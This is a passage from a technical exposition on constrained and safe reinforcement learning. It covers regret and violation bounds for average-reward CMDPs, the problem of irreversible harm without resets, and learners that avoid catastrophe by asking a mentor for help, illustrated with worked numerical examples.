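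SPOT can then use Lagrangian updates to plan with either the strict or the lenient end of that interval. Both versions have regret and signed violation of Õ(√T), so even the strict version doesn't guarantee that every episode is safe. An operator can also blend the two thresholds, but the theorems cover only the strict and lenient versions.

SPOT learns how much of a measured cost is acceptable, but it cannot detect harm that the measurements omit. Suppose the fast action injures someone every time, but a faulty sensor records only one injury in five. The policy "always fast" then looks optimal, because it earns 1 per episode and its recorded average cost is 0.2, below the limit of 0.25. It injures someone in all 10,000 episodes, whereas the intended limit permits an average of 2,500 injuries.

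A good regret bound makes this worse, because every slow episode adds 0.8 to regret against the mistaken benchmark. A learner with regret of at most 100 plays slow at most 125 times, so it must cause at least 9,875 injuries, even if it learns the threshold of 0.25 perfectly.

Some stricter constraints would detect the problem. A CVaR limit of 0.25 with β = 0.05 would reject "always fast", because the recorded cost is 1 in a fifth of episodes. The first-damage rule would drop fast after the first recorded injury. But if the sensor records no injuries, every method in the table would accept fast. The learner would receive the same data as in an environment where fast is harmless, so no algorithm that relies on those data could distinguish the two environments.

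Suppose the designer knows that, for every action, the sensor records on average at least a fraction q of the true cost. Then a limit of qα on recorded cost keeps the true expected cost at or below α. With q = 0.2, the limit becomes 0.05, and the learner may again play fast at most a quarter of the time. But the designer needs a source other than the sensor to determine q, such as hospital records to compare with the sensor's log.

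## Harm that cannot be undone

In the episodic model, every episode starts from the same state, even if the previous one ended in a crash, so a single mistake can add at most H to the violation. The proofs for optimistic algorithms depend on this reset, because the learner corrects its estimates by visiting the states it misjudged and must be able to try again afterward.

A simulator can restart, and a web service can do the same by moving on to a new visitor. After a road crash, engineers can replace a wrecked car, but they cannot undo a pedestrian's injuries.

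### One long run with a way back

Some theorists drop episodes and study a single run of T steps, so T here counts steps. The constraint limits the long-run average cost per step, and the benchmark is the best long-run average reward r* that a policy can earn within that limit. The two totals add up what happens at each step:

regret = Σₜ (r* − rₜ), violation = Σₜ (cₜ − α).

Regret and constraint violation are both signed totals, so good steps can offset bad ones. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, note that controlling both totals at once is harder in the non-episodic case than in the episodic one, because nothing resets the state. Theorists therefore assume that the environment itself lets the agent recover from bad states.

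The assumption comes in several strengths. For a delivery robot in a building, the environment is ergodic if the robot keeps returning to every room whatever policy it follows (the formal definition also rules out fixed cycles). It is communicating if, for any two rooms, some policy takes the robot from one to the other, even if a bad policy could leave it stuck in a corner forever. A weakly communicating environment may also contain states that the robot leaves for good under every policy, such as the crate it arrived in. A building with a staircase that the robot can fall down but not climb satisfies none of these definitions if the robot can choose to stay upstairs.

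The diameter D measures how long recovery can take. It is the longest average time needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each ordered pair of states. If a breakdown takes 300 steps to repair, D is at least 300, and if nobody can repair it, D is infinite. The crate also makes D infinite, but harmlessly. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) reports an algorithm with regret of order √T in an unconstrained problem with infinite diameter.

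Singh and colleagues prove that for every learner there is a problem in which

expected regret + λ* × expected violation ≥ 0.015 × √(DSAT),

where λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. With several constraints, the left-hand side includes one such term for each. The proof charges λ* per unit of cost, which turns the CMDP into an ordinary problem with a known lower bound. It limits the weighted sum only. Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, list √(DSAT) as a lower bound on regret and on violation separately, but the theorem does not give that, because a learner can lower either total by letting the other grow.

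The formula also shows how sufficiently slow recovery can have the same effect as no recovery. With S = 10, A = 5 and T = 1,000,000 steps, √(DSAT) is about 71,000 for D = 100. It equals T when D reaches 20,000, which is 2% of the run. Up to the constant 0.015, a repair that takes this long can therefore make the loss linear.

### Algorithms for the single run

Singh and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL-CMDP, plans optimistically and keeps each policy for about T^(1/3) steps. They prove that cumulative regret and cumulative constraint violation are both at most order T^(2/3) in unichain environments, where every policy eventually settles into a single set of states.

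Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, improved this to √T regret and constant violation for ergodic environments, where the learner keeps visiting every state whatever policy it follows. For weakly communicating environments, they split the run into blocks and plan each block as a finite-horizon problem, which gives T^(2/3) for both regret and violation. They can reach √T by also limiting how much the planned values vary between states, but this makes the planning problem nonconvex, and nobody knows how to solve it efficiently.

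Provodin and colleagues obtain a bound of Õ(DS√(AT)) for communicating environments with an algorithm that draws a plausible environment at random and plans for it. The bound holds on average over environments drawn from a known prior distribution. It can hold only if steps can offset one another, but their printed definition takes the positive part at every step. Under that definition, every step in slow/fast would add to either total regret or total constraint violation, so at least one of them would grow linearly for any learner.

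In September 2026, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, achieved √T for both totals in weakly communicating environments with a polynomial-time algorithm. A Lagrange multiplier causes trouble in this setting because each update changes the reward the learner plans for, and with it all the estimated values. Yu and colleagues instead make the running violation z part of the state. Their learner plans for the reward

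r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the running violation after the step. Φ is zero for negative z, rises quadratically up to z = √T and then rises in a straight line with slope 2/ρ. The charge per unit of cost therefore depends on z, but the reward function never changes. With T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.25, the charge is 0.08z. It reaches 0.8, the correct price in slow/fast, when the running violation is 10, and it stops rising at 8.

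Over the whole run the Φ terms cancel except for the last one, so the learner's total is its ordinary reward minus Φ of the final violation. The analysis shows that

regret + Φ(final violation) ≤ Õ(√T).

Since Φ is never negative, this bounds regret. It also limits violation. Violation can lower regret by at most 1/ρ per unit, plus a total of order √T, while Φ rises by 2/ρ per unit once violation exceeds √T.

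The learner has to know ρ, the rewards and costs, and how strongly the starting state affects the optimal policy's total reward and cost. The algorithm is described as efficient, but it takes on the order of S²AT^(5/2) operations. For 10 states, 5 actions and a million steps, that is 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 16 years at a billion operations per second. In simulations of 32,000 steps, its regret and violation both grew sublinearly, while the efficient block method of Chen and colleagues had negative regret and linear violation.

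| Source | Environment | Regret | Signed violation | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Unichain | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | In expectation |
| Chen and colleagues | Ergodic | √T | Constant | Mixing and hitting times known |
| Chen and colleagues | Weakly communicating | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | Efficient |
| Chen and colleagues | Weakly communicating | √T | √T | No efficient planning method known |
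| Provodin and colleagues | Communicating | √T | √T | Average over a prior |
| Yu and colleagues | Weakly communicating | √T | √T | Efficient; ρ and two spans known |

### Two unmarked doors

Suppose a learner must go through one of two unmarked doors, each leading to a room with no exit. One room has a cost of 1 at every later step, and the other has no cost. Let the limit be 0, so that violation equals total cost.

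This environment has two versions, with the rooms swapped. The learner can't observe any difference between them before it chooses, so it takes the left door with the same probability p in both. It is trapped with probability p in one version and 1 − p in the other, so in at least one version it is trapped with probability at least one half. In that version, expected violation is at least about T/2, or 5,000 over 10,000 steps. A limit of 0.25 would reduce this to about T/4, or 2,500, which still grows linearly in T.

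Even if the learner can wait in the corridor, its regret is still linear in at least one version. Suppose waiting violates no constraint and gives no reward, while the good room gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad room gives 0. At any step, the learner's probabilities of being in the good room in the two versions add up to at most 1, because a learner that has gone left in one version would also have gone left in the other. The benchmark collects a total reward of about T in each version, so the two regrets add up to about T or more, and at least one of them is about T/2 or more. A learner that waits forever avoids all violation but has regret of about T in both versions.

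*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A better algorithm cannot solve it, because the data available before the choice are the same whichever door is safe. Even a million steps of observing the corridor would not help. The agent learns the answer one step after going through a door, when it is too late to use it, and a longer run only increases the loss.

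If the environment reset the learner to the corridor every 20 steps, the learner could try a door, remember what was behind it, and choose correctly from the second episode on. Its total violation would be at most 20, however long the run.

Some definitions of regret leave out the lasting loss from an irreversible mistake. Plaut and colleagues point out that one common approach compares the learner with the best policy from its current state. Once the learner is in the bad room, every action is equally good, so its regret is zero from then on, and an algorithm can have an excellent bound of this kind even if it gets trapped.

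### How good the outside information has to be

A sign on one of the doors would help only as much as it is reliable. If it is right 90% of the time, a learner that follows it has an expected violation of about 1,000 over 10,000 steps. Keeping this within √T = 100 requires a sign that is wrong at most 1% of the time. For a million steps, the limit falls to 0.1%.

Small risks of irreversible harm also add up. Suppose a learner has a 1/√T chance of causing a fatal accident at each of T steps. The risks sum to √T, which is a good sublinear bound by the usual standard because the average risk per step tends to zero as T grows. But for T = 10,000 the risk is 1% per step, and the chance of finishing without a fatal accident is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For this chance to approach 1 as T grows, the total risk must tend to zero, so the risk per step must shrink faster than 1/T.

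*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how a learner can avoid irreversible harm. In each round, the learner sees a situation and chooses an action. The payoff is the probability that this action avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of finishing the run without catastrophe. The learner never observes payoffs and can learn only by asking a mentor, who shows the action they would take in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's probability of finishing without catastrophe minus the learner's. The aim is for both regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to tend to zero as the run gets longer.

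### Why asking is not enough by itself

A mentor's answer covers one situation, so a learner that keeps meeting new situations has to generalise. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the learner takes the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

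Even with this assumption, their first theorem shows that worst-case regret tends to 1 for any learner whose number of questions grows more slowly than T. In the worst case, such a learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The construction places situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides it into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the learner identify the safe action in the next.

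With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a learner that asks 1,000 questions knows the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. The average risk per mistake is only 1 in 40,000, but together the mistakes reduce the chance of survival to about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The construction works only if the mentor's choices follow no learnable pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The class must either have finite Littlestone dimension, or have finite VC dimension while the situations are not too concentrated in any one place. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of choices the class can reproduce.

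### What the learner does, and how often it asks

The algorithm in the 2025 paper asks the mentor at random moments and uses the answers to learn to predict the mentor, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks the mentor, and copies the mentor's action, whenever the situation is unfamiliar, meaning that it lies further than a threshold ε from every stored situation in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. This second rule limits how bad each mistake can be.

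With one-dimensional situations and T = 1,000,000 rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner asks about T^(3/4), or 31,600, random questions and mispredicts the mentor about T/31,600, or 32, times. The threshold is 1/√T = 0.001, so each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, and the total added risk is at most about 0.03. The distance rule adds only about 1,000 questions. For the same case, the 2024 algorithm has a smaller bound on added risk, 0.01, but asks about 100,000 questions.

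For situations described by n numbers, the newer bounds are

added risk: T^(−1/(2n+2)), questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The share of rounds in which the learner asks a question is then also T^(−1/(2n+2)). For n = 10, which is few numbers for describing a traffic scene, this is T^(−1/22), which falls to 0.1 only when T reaches 10²². Until then, the theorem allows a learner that asks in more than a tenth of all rounds and still adds more than 10% to the risk.

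A learner can avoid catastrophe and still earn little reward. The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could also earn high reward in a single run with irreversible actions. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues showed that it can under the same kind of conditions. For environments with infinitely many states, no resets and no guaranteed way back, they proved that an algorithm exists whose regret and number of questions are both sublinear. Regret is the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus the reward the learner earns, so one irreversible mistake can add to it at every later step. The regret bound is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is what one would expect if the learner has a chance of T^(−1/(2n+2)) of leaving the mentor's path and could lose up to T by doing so.

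The proof needs no new algorithm. Because the learner never sees the payoffs, its behaviour satisfies the safety bound for every admissible payoff function at once. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs afterwards that represent the probabilities of moving to particular states. They conclude from the bound that the learner's path stays close to the mentor's.

### Is a mentor too much to assume?

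The obvious objection is that the mentor already knows the answer. This is true in the corridor, where one question solves the problem only because the mentor knows what is behind the doors. If nobody has ever opened them, the mentor guesses too, and the learner copies the guess.

The bounds also don't guarantee that the learner will be safer than its mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per step has only a 37% chance of avoiding one for 10,000 steps, so a learner with zero regret would cause a catastrophe in 63% of runs of that length. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee becomes trivial for a mentor who is bound to fail eventually. They argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the system if no such mentor exists.

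The mentor must also answer before the learner acts, at moments that the learner picks. A doctor supervising a slow diagnosis can do this, but a backup driver who has been idle for an hour may not manage it in the second before a collision, which is the kind of unfamiliar situation that triggers a question. The learner also has to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar. It doesn't need to know L or how to describe situations numerically, but it needs a reliable measure of the distance between them. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the cancer risk jumped at 3 mm, the two cases would still be close on a measure based on size alone, so the learner would not ask.

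A known baseline policy, as in S-OPS, is in one respect a stronger assumption than a mentor. The learner has the safe policy for every state from the start, along with a bound on its cost, and it observes costs as it learns. With a mentor, the learner sees one of the mentor's actions at a time and never observes costs.

But the baseline protects the system only when there are resets, because S-OPS still sometimes plays uncertified policies. Suppose that playing fast even once destroyed the system in slow/fast. A learner that played fast with the permitted probability of 0.25 would meet the expected-cost limit in every episode, but would have less than a 6% chance of surviving ten episodes. Without resets, the learner could use the baseline safely by following it forever, but its regret would then grow linearly whenever a better policy exists.

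Using a mentor removes the need for resets by lowering the target. S-OPS approaches the reward of the best policy that obeys the constraint, even if its baseline earns nothing, whereas the learner of Plaut and colleagues is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance. They report one exception, Kosoy (2019), in which the learner can end up better than its mentor. That result requires finitely many states and candidate environments, and a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.
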